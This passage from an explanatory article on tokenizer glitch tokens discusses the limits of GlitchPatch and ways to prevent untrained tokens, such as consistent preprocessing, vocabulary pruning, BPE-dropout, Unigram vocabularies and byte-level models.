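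GlitchPatch has to run between the tokenizer and the model, so users of a closed chat service can't install it themselves. Its list also works for only one version of a model, and the developer has to rebuild it after further training or a change to the vocabulary. Building the list took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

### Preventing glitch tokens

Developers can avoid many glitch tokens by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, as the low count for GPT-NeoX suggests. Land and Bartolo also recommend preparing the text in the same way at every stage. For example, if a developer removes carriage returns from the training text but not from users' messages, the model may receive tokens it was never trained on.

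One suggested fix is to limit how much a single document can contribute to a merge, which could prevent cases like the long variable name in StarCoder2. A short trial run can reveal other problems before the expensive training begins. These measures take little effort, but a developer who reuses another company's tokenizer cannot control the text used to build it.

Pruning the vocabulary would remove rare tokens directly and free space for more useful ones, but the tokenizer may need a rare token to build a common one. A developer could keep "rastructure" as an intermediate step and prevent the tokenizer from passing it to the model. GlitchPatch does roughly this after training.

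Another option is *BPE-dropout*, which randomly skips merges during training so the model sees fragments that would otherwise be rare. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that nobody had directly compared such methods on the best models of the time. The Unigram method, a different way to build a vocabulary, avoids leftover fragments, but few developers use it.

A model can also read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" would reach the model as 18 familiar bytes. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values. The other 13 would remain untrained, but they never appear in valid text.

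Reading bytes is slower because the model has to process 18 units where GPT-2 processes one and GPT-4 processes five. Some designs compensate with special first and last layers, or by doing more computation at some positions than at others. Land and Bartolo reported in 2024 that few developers had adopted these designs. Reading bytes would prevent a username from becoming a single untrained token, but the model would still have to work out what an unfamiliar name or invented word means.
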